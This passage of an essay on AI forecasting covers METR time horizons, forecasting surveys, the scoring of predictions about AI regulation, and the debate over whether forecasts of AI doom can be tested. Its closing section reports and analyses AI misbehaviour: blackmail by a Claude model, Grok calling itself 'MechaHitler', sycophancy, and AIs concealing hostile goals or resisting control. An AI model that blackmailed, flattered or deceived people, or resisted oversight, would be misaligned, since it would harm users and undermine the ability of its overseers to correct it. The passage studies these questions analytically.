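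Their central estimate already looks too late. A horizon of 27 hours needs 2.6 more doublings to reach 167 hours. That would take until around October 2027 at four months per doubling, or around June 2028 at seven. Kwa and colleagues had separately calculated that the faster trend of 2024–2025 would probably produce a one-month horizon around 2027, but they had little confidence in a trend based on only seven models.

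Some people have expected progress to speed up sharply, and others have expected it to slow down. Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. METR's estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was 2.3 hours. Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without the large jumps he had thought plausible. In early 2026, the post *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace METR reported in November, so there is no sign of the slowdown yet.

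The main reason to expect a further speed-up is that AI now helps to build AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. All the forecasters in Lifland's group now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

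Ajeya Cotra used this method in a forecast published on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. The longest time horizon on METR's tasks was then 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. Doubling times of seven months (16 hours) and four months (39 hours) give nearly the same range.

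A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is much closer to her original forecast. The year isn't over and the tasks have changed, but she probably raised her forecast too much. The Opus 4.6 estimate was weak evidence, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, though she had also seen agents write large programs such as a C compiler.

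She was too cautious about mathematics. In January she was about 80% confident that, at the end of 2026, AI would still be unable to write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That forecast has looked wrong since November, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reported that Alpöge and Claude had found the proof together, though people could argue about whether this counts as "from scratch".

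Most people's ranges are too narrow. Carlini found the overconfidence described earlier on all 30 of his questions about 2027 and 2030. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI labs would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Others thought that the best AI system would beat at most half the entrants in a programming contest, which existing models could probably do already. Wider ranges would have helped these readers, but so would looking up what existing models could do.

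A forecaster can widen a range by varying the doubling time. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling every four months gives about 260 hours in December 2027, and a doubling every seven months gives about 100. Allowing also for a slowdown to twelve months or a speed-up to two gives a range from about 60 to 2,400 hours. This range is very wide, but a narrower one would leave out the real possibility of a speed-up.

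### From test tasks to real work

A forecast of METR's time horizon can be right and still be a poor guide to what AI does in an office. The research group Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Developers train models heavily in these areas because software can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

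METR has begun to test some of these other abilities. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From the benchmarks, he puts the 80% time horizon (the length of task that AI completes with 80% success) at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Calculated from his ratios, the horizon for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

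Naam's benchmark figure is converted from a different index of AI capabilities, and it seems too high. METR's own figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. If horizons for 80% success are still about five times shorter, the equivalent would be about 5.4 hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes instead of 133 times. Part of the remaining gap may depend on whose time is counted, since a job that takes a newcomer ten hours may take an experienced employee one. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict.

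### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-range questions went with particular views about the distant future. So far 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. The results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* include the average probabilities that the two groups gave to what actually happened in AI:

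| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters did worse on every question. Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' gives likelihood ratios between 2.2 and 3.7. The four outcomes weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have underestimated all four. The evidence for trusting the experts more about AI is therefore somewhere between one of these ratios and their product, which is about 65, or six bits.

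Forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake with AI. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate.

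Individual forecasters couldn't beat either of two simple rules: always predicting no change, and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat "no change" but not enough to beat the trend. This is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it seems, because many of the questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Still, a forecaster who departs from the trend needs a good reason.

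People's short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. With only 38 resolved questions, each person's accuracy depends a good deal on luck, which could hide a weak connection. For now, a good record on near-term questions is little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

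### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about AI in the coming year, organised by the website AI Digest. (This is the contest mentioned earlier that ranked 413 entrants.) Most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years of it. They were also unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. An analysis by Epoch AI gives the results:

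| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
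| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with Cybench as the main exception. But many respondents had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to about 72%. According to the AI Futures Project, 275 of the 413 ranked entrants answered after the announcement. Cotra, who came third, answered a week before it. She underestimated the top score on FrontierMath and overestimated it on nearly every other benchmark.

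Forecasters' written explanations suggest why they misjudged Cybench. Some reasoned from the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending the trend in its scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores, which might alarm regulators and the public. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters expected the score to rise quickly to about 90%, where many benchmarks level off, but it stopped short of that for no obvious reason.

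The revenue forecast was about half the true figure. The question was about annualised revenue (December's revenue multiplied by twelve), but some people may have taken it to mean the total for the year. Epoch AI doubts this mattered much, because anyone who multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate would have got the same answer either way. The starting figure was a bigger problem because it relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion.

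The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion if applied to $6.4 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8 times. Many respondents had extended the earlier trend of two to three times a year, which gave too low an answer.

Respondents, by contrast, overestimated the rise in public concern. A few expected job losses or safety worries to push the share above 5%. Epoch AI suspects that most simply picked a small round number such as 1% or 2%. But the share started at 0.4%, so reaching 2% would have required a fivefold increase, and it rose by only about half.

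Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three happened. OpenAI abolished the category that a fourth question asked about. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, though three related questions are too few to show much about skill. The forecast for weapons was low because many respondents didn't expect models to give meaningful help to people with little training.

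As in the tournament, short-term accuracy didn't settle the larger argument. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to economic impact.

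### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher.

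A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but on such a small test, solving a few more problems can look like five years of progress in a few weeks.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon for 80% success. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which matches a doubling every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If METR's 27-hour horizon in November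 corresponds to about 5.4 hours at 80% success, the forecast was already too low by then.

The panel's next milestone was a horizon of eight hours at 80% success. The median expert expected it in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, a model would get from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours by about the end of February 2027. The median expert can be right only if the trend slows sharply, and forecasters who agree with that date should be able to say what will cause the slowdown.

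## Measuring how much a safe prediction says: the case of AI regulation

Forecasts of benchmark scores or revenue can be badly wrong, but a forecast that AI regulation will increase is almost sure to be counted as right. This is because lawmakers have been passing more AI laws for years, and so many different events would count as an increase.

US states show the trend most clearly. The figures for 2020 and 2025 come from Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly report on AI, and the others from an earlier edition of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*:

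| Year | AI laws passed by US states |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 |
| 2020 | fewer than 10 |
| 2023 | 49 |
| 2024 | 131 |
| 2025 | 150 |

Over the same nine years, the yearly number of AI laws passed by G20 countries rose from 0 to 11, and the number of AI-related US federal regulations from 1 to 58.

### What would count as more regulation

Suppose someone predicted at the end of 2025 that AI regulation would increase in 2026. Any one of these events could have made the prediction look right:

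- Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots.
- Iowa and Washington restricted health insurers' use of AI.
- Connecticut and Nebraska passed laws on prices set by AI.
- Idaho limited where data centres can buy water for cooling.
- Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits of some large AI developers.
- The European Union banned AI systems that make realistic nude images of people without their consent.

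Moves to reduce regulation would not have refuted the prediction. Colorado greatly narrowed its law against discrimination by algorithms, but other states were passing new laws at the time. Some laws that limit regulation even add to the count of AI laws. Stanford HAI counts every state law whose text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and its list of prominent state AI laws includes one from Montana that restricts the government's power to regulate computing. Stanford HAI warns that the number of laws does not measure their significance.

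Predicting that a particular bill will pass is much riskier. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) cites a count in which 136 of 1,136 state AI bills, or 12%, became law, so such a prediction would usually be wrong. But even with only 50 independent bills, each with a 12% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.88⁵⁰, or 99.8%.

### Counting the bits

The log score can measure how much a forecast adds to the base rate. If the forecaster gives an event a probability of *p* and the base rate is *b*, the forecaster's gain in bits is

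$$\log_2\frac{p}{b}\ \text{ if the event happens, and }\ \log_2\frac{1-p}{1-b}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

Here are the results for three forecasts. The last column is the average gain that forecasters can expect if their own probability is correct.

| Forecast | Base rate | Gain if it happens | Gain if not | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 95% | 0.03 | −0.74 | 0.007 |
| 60% | 20% | 1.58 | −1.00 | 0.55 |
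| 10% | 1% | 3.32 | −0.14 | 0.21 |

A forecaster would need 53 successes at 97% to gain as much as from one success at 60%, and one failure at 97% would cancel the gains from about 25 successes. Even a correct forecast of 100% gains only 0.07 bits when the base rate is 95%.

The ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, gives the opposite impression. If both events happen, the 97% forecast scores 0.0009 and the 60% forecast scores 0.16, so the person who said almost nothing seems far more accurate.

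Departing from the base rate doesn't by itself improve a forecaster's score. If the event had a 20% chance, people who say 60% will lose 0.48 bits on average. The gain also depends on which base rate the grader uses. Against a base rate of 40% instead of 20%, a successful 60% forecast gains only 0.58 bits. Graders should choose the base rate before they know the outcome, because otherwise they can make any successful forecast look impressive by claiming that nobody expected it.

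### Asking about particular laws and dates

One way to test the prediction of more regulation is to ask whether US states will pass more AI laws in 2026 than in 2025. Brennen (2026) reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that states had passed 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier, although years of growth had made an increase seem likely. His centre at New York University counted 159 for the whole of 2025. To exceed that total, states would need to pass at least 51 more in the second half of 2026, compared with the 38 they passed in the second half of 2025.

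Other measures of AI regulation rose. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* reports 1,200 state AI bills introduced in 2025, and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports more than 1,500 for 2026, though the two sources may count bills differently. California and New York already had laws on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois.

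| Measure of state regulation | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced | 1,200 | more than 1,500 |
| AI laws passed by July 1 | 121 | 109 |
| States that had passed an AI law by July 1 | 39 | 29 |
| States with a frontier-model law | 2 | 3 |

Someone who predicted "more regulation" can cite the first and last rows, and someone who predicted less can cite the middle two.

In 2025 the US Congress came close to blocking most of these laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version made this a condition of receiving federal money. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, unexpectedly allowed the provision to stay in the bill, but Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025)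 still called its passage "far from certain". The Senate then removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

The outcome wasn't obvious beforehand, despite that result. Two days before the vote, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* quotes its author's remark from the next day that AI safety groups kept "losing every single major policy fight". Less than 24 hours after that remark, Blackburn had abandoned the deal and the ban had failed. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes Neil Chilson as explaining that Republican leaders knew they had lost and arranged a nearly unanimous vote to reunite their party. He called it "a really close win" for the ban's opponents.

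If the ban had passed, the prediction that regulation would increase would probably still have come true. States could have kept passing laws they couldn't enforce, and other countries would have passed their own.

Putting a date on a question doesn't always make it hard. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* asked whether the United States would pass a federal law regulating AI before 2026. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and no such law passed. A forecast of 1% scored only 0.06 bits better than a forecast of 5%. But even this answer depended on what counted as regulating AI. In May 2025 the United States passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including ones made by AI. Stanford HAI lists it as an AI law, while the RAND question's background says that it doesn't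 directly regulate AI.

The change in Europe's rules would also have been hard to predict a year earlier. The EU's AI Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" AI systems from August 2, 2026. In July 2025, when companies were asking for a delay, a European Commission spokesperson said, "There is no pause." Four months later, on November 19, the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would change the law. When an agreement followed in 2026, The Brussels Times still called it a surprise in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

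The law delaying the duties took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before they would have applied. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. If 20% was a fair baseline in July 2025 for the chance of a delay, anyone who forecast 60% at that time gained 1.58 bits over the baseline.

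The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties because technical standards were late, but it also contains the new ban on AI-made nude images. A person who had predicted only "more regulation" could therefore cite this law as confirmation too.

The United States moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked earlier federal AI rules, and that December it issued an executive order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. By July 2026, however, the administration had restricted or delayed the release of leading models on national-security grounds, according to Brennen, even though it had consistently opposed state rules for frontier models.

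A forecaster might have been asked in January 2026 whether the federal government would restrict or delay the release of a leading model on national-security grounds by early July. If the baseline was 1%, a forecaster who said 10% would have gained 3.3 bits, the largest gain in the table above, despite thinking the event unlikely. A grader who only counts how often the outcome the forecaster thought more likely came true would mark this forecast as a failure.

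### Hit rates and difficulty

A hit rate, the share of predictions that come true, means little without a baseline. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has one of the longest public records of graded AI predictions. In each edition, it makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which it grades in the following edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial success counts as half.

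A hit rate of 48% is impressive if the average prediction had a base rate of 20%, but no better than tossing a coin if the base rate was 50%. A forecaster who gave every prediction a 48% chance would have gained about 0.28 bits per prediction over the 20% baseline and about 0.001 over the 50% baseline. According to the report, most of its predictions concern events with low base rates, and predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". Low base rates are plausible for many of the predictions, but the report includes no base rates or probabilities, so nobody can calculate the real gain.

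The full list, in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), mixes very easy predictions with hard ones. One correct prediction was that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. Waymo drove the most of the companies named, with 1.45 million miles. Another was that there would be "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments" in the year from late 2023. This was close to certain, because international agreements with binding rules usually take much longer than a year. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* still includes it among the successes.

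The prediction in 2024 that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests was much harder. DeepSeek-R1 did this within three months. This prediction and the one about self-driving cars count equally in the hit rate.

The comparison between subjects has the same problem. In the predictions made up to 2024, the authors scored 75% on industry, 67% on policy and 38% on geopolitics, counting partial successes as half. They conclude that they are better at predicting technology companies than dealmakers and governments, but they may have made easier predictions about industry. There are also only six predictions on policy and four on geopolitics, so changing one grade from a miss to a hit would raise the geopolitics score from 38% to 63%.

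The authors grade their own predictions and publish a reason for each verdict so that readers can disagree. Some verdicts are generous. In 2021 they predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best one with a tenth of the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model they cite as a success had about a fifth of the parameters and scored 89.5%, against 90.9% for the larger one. Under their own rules, a threshold that was "approached but not crossed" counts as a partial, but they recorded a hit.

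They have also treated similar cases differently. They marked one prediction as partly right with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time", and another as a miss because it had not quite happened yet. Another prediction was that a large AI company would acquire a chip company. According to a note in the list, the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". The prediction became a hit, although they say they never edit the original wording.

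Stricter grading would not change the record much. If three of the 33 hits became partials, the hit rate would fall from 48% to 43%. Uncertainty about the base rates matters far more, because the same hit rate could be a strong record or no evidence of skill, depending on what those base rates are.

The authors could remove most of this uncertainty by giving a probability for each new prediction and asking a few outsiders for theirs before publication, then using the outsiders' average as the baseline. This would also make some misses look better. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. If the authors had given the prediction a 30% chance and the outsiders 10%, the miss would have lowered the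 authors' score by only 0.36 bits relative to the baseline, and readers would have seen that the authors thought the outcome more likely than outsiders did.

### When safe predictions are useful

A forecast can add almost nothing to the base rate and still be worth acting on. The CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, expects states to keep legislating on AI in 2027 and beyond. It campaigns for a single national approach, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the number of state laws, but this forecast would be safe whoever made it. The forecast matters to a small company because, as Engine points out, a business with users in a dozen states can face a dozen different sets of obligations.

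Suppose preparing for new state laws costs such a company $50,000, and being caught unprepared would cost it $500,000. It should prepare if the chance of a law that affects it is above 10%. A manager would prepare whether the forecast was 95% or 97%, so the extra information is worth nothing to them. But either forecast could save a lot of money for a manager who had never thought about state laws.

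Safe predictions are also useful for correcting people who reject the obvious forecast. Such people are often wrong, as in the tournament where simple extrapolation did better than individual forecasters. After the administration's December 2025 order against state AI laws, someone might have expected the states to give up and put the chance of their passing at least 50 AI laws by July at 30%. A forecaster who said 97% would have gained 1.7 bits over this person, but only 0.03 bits over someone who had looked up the previous year's count and said 95%. The right baseline for judging a prediction's value is therefore what its audience believes.

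The safe prediction of "more regulation" doesn't help a chatbot company decide whether to add age checks. Brennen found that states agree on requiring warnings that a chatbot isn't human, but Republican-backed bills are more likely to require strong age verification. The company therefore needs probabilities for particular rules in the states where it has users.

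## Testing whether a forecast of catastrophe can be refuted

A prediction of more regulation is safe because so many different events would make it come true. Only one event would make a forecast of human extinction come true, yet critics often call such forecasts unfalsifiable. They can mean several different things by this:

- No observation could count against the forecast. Someone who takes hostile behaviour by an AI system as a sign of hostility, and friendly behaviour as a sign that the system is hiding its hostility, will never have a reason to lower their estimate.
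- The decisive observation comes too late. If anyone is alive in 2101, AI did not cause human extinction by 2100, but that won't help people who have to decide in 2027 whether to build a more powerful system. If nobody is alive, nobody can collect on a bet.
- The forecast agrees with its rivals about everything before the end. Two people can expect the same products, benchmark scores and accidents for ten years, and opposite outcomes in the eleventh.

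A forecast can have one of these faults without the others. For example, survivors could easily refute the forecast for 2100, so its main fault is that the test comes so late.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very different from people's. They predict that these AIs, once more powerful than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. Their main analogy is with evolution. They think predicting what a trained AI will want is just as hard as it would have been to predict that natural selection would produce a species that enjoys ice cream.

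Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse the book of offering parables instead of a theory that data could refute. They aren't neutral, since they founded Mechanize, a company that works to automate jobs, and they say their critics expect this work to destroy the world. They argue that a theory about how training works should also predict something about earlier systems, and they call a theory that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand an example of a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

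Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence from existing systems. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would both be helpful in typical situations, but say the two should differ in unusual ones. Their examples include Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. They say these cases are just what one would expect if AIs have "alien drives", and not if it is easy to make AIs nice.

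Barnett and his co-authors answer that all of this behaviour is human, since even Hitler was a person. That leaves three theories: AIs have alien drives, they have human ones, or they are easy to make nice. An observation can count against one theory without distinguishing between the other two. Suppose that a leading model had a 60% chance of committing blackmail under either of the first two theories and a 10% chance under the third. Seeing blackmail would then favour alien drives over niceness by 6 to 1, but wouldn't favour alien drives over human ones.

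In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. offers GPT-4o's unexplained obsession with spirals as a better candidate for an alien drive. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be reassuring, since ordinary people have supported genocide.

It is harder to settle whether AI's good behaviour counts against the forecast. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained these models to sound friendly, so their friendliness is weak evidence of their goals. Some Claude models even resist attempts to make them harmful, but *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that a model whose goal was only a crude substitute for harmlessness would resist too. Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of well-behaved AI to suspecting that a co-worker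 who brings home-made cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. That is possible, but implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

The cookies are hardly evidence either way, since a friend and a poisoner would both bring them. The poisoning theory is implausible because so few co-workers are poisoners. Nobody has a comparable record of how superintelligent AIs behave, so the two sides are arguing about the starting probability. Barnett and his co-authors set it low because they think training shapes an AI about as predictably as upbringing shapes a person. Yudkowsky and Soares set it high because they think many different goals would produce the same friendly behaviour, and most of those goals would be deadly in a much more powerful AI.

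S.K. adds that no known model could take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by trying. If so, both sides should expect to see no attempts.

The theory of alien drives can still be tested against evidence. If bad behaviour in unusual situations raises its probability, good behaviour in those situations must lower it. With the figures above, finding that a model never resorted to blackmail would favour niceness over alien drives by 90 to 40. By citing the bad cases as evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares have accepted a test that the theory could have failed.

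### Whether the evidence will come in time

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the most important test can happen only once. Engineers can experiment on AI while it is too weak to kill everyone, but their methods then have to work the first time on an AI that could. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, took the same view in its 2024 communications strategy. It wrote that the most worrying capabilities can't really be demonstrated, and that "by the time they can, it will be too late", but it supported other people's efforts to demonstrate earlier warning signs.

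Barnett and his co-authors instead expect a long middle period in which AIs are about as powerful as Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. These AIs would sometimes resist control and sometimes fail, and engineers would learn from the failures. Barnett and his co-authors also note that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding and fixing problems.

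People can test part of this disagreement by checking whether methods that controlled one generation of models still work on the next, and whether AIs start to resist control in ways that cause limited harm. Repeated success would support Barnett's side, though it couldn't rule out failure at a much higher level of capability.

### Predicting the end but not the way there

Matthew Barnett had made a more general version of the charge in 2024, in a reply to MIRI's strategy. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He complained that MIRI's researchers "rarely provide any novel predictions about what will happen before AI doom". He argued that anyone who understood AI well enough to be so confident of doom should be able to predict something distinctive about the years before it.

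According to Barnett, Yudkowsky's answer is that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. This is sometimes true. A player who can't guess the chess program Stockfish's next move can still be sure of losing to it. Nobody knows when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in a billion billion. However, people have watched Stockfish win and atoms decay many times. Barnett also objects that the chess comparison assumes a contest between one human side and one AI side that wants to win.

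As another participant in that discussion pointed out, other long-range forecasts do have implications for the years in between. Someone who predicts the climate of 2100 can't say whether it will rain in two months, but nearly always has some expectation for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before then, though perhaps not what colour it is. Critics can't reasonably demand the date of every AI breakthrough from MIRI, but they can fairly ask what its theory implies about the next few years that other theories don't.

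### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction or something comparably bad above 50%, replied to Barnett that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If a pessimist and an optimist expect the same events until it is too late, the optimist's theory is as unfalsifiable as the pessimist's. Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions for the next several years. Barnett's complaint was therefore about what MIRI had failed to predict, and he didn't apply it to everyone who expects a catastrophe.

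Kokotajlo also argued that the pessimists had made risky predictions, but in a dispute with different opponents. When most people thought AGI wasn't coming at all, he said, MIRI predicted that it would come and would kill everyone. As AI improved, many of those people switched to "it's coming, but it won't kill everyone" and began to complain that the pessimists' theory was untestable.

How much credit the pessimists deserve for predicting rapid progress depends on which part of their forecast came true. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance that it would cause extinction if it came. Their estimate of the chance of extinction is then 6%. If rapid progress raises the 30% to 90%, that estimate rises to 18%. The increase is justified, but the 20%, which is the figure that people who already expect superintelligence dispute, hasn't changed.

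MIRI's record on the details is also mixed. Critics in the same discussion recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program and had dismissed the neural networks that now dominate AI. Barnett and his co-authors say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that AI with today's abilities would be so easy to make friendly.

Kokotajlo held that if one of two rival theories is falsifiable, the other must be too. Martin Randall disagreed. He argued that if Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the theory that he will never return, but another day without a return would not refute the theory that he will return some day. Kokotajlo answered that each such day is slight evidence against the second theory, and that enough of them would come close to refuting it. Randall also gave the example of a theory that the sky may be green or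 not green, which no observation of the sky could contradict, whatever the rival theory is.

Randall found a similar weakness in MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, which implied that an AI could, among other things, make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis. He thinks these predictions have aged very well, but they had no dates, so a Claude without charisma in 2025 would not have refuted the prediction that an AI can be charismatic.

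Bayes' rule shows that both positions are partly right. Suppose a test has ten possible results. A vague theory assigns 10% to each, while a sharp theory assigns 70% to one result and divides the remaining 30% equally among the others. If the favoured result occurs, the odds shift toward the sharp theory by a factor of 7. If any other result occurs, they shift toward the vague theory by a factor of 3. Kokotajlo is right that such a test always compares two theories. But the comparison requires a probability from each, so a theory that implies no probabilities can't gain support over any rival, and in that sense it is empty on its own.

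A forecast can be hard to check and still be true. If nobody can test the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, nobody can test the claim that it wouldn't, so a rule against untestable claims would count against both and be useless. The lack of a test is a better reason to doubt confidence in either claim than to reject one of them. A forecaster who gives a probability of 99% or 0.001% on a question that nobody can check needs a very good argument for ruling out the alternatives.

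### Whether governments should use extinction probabilities

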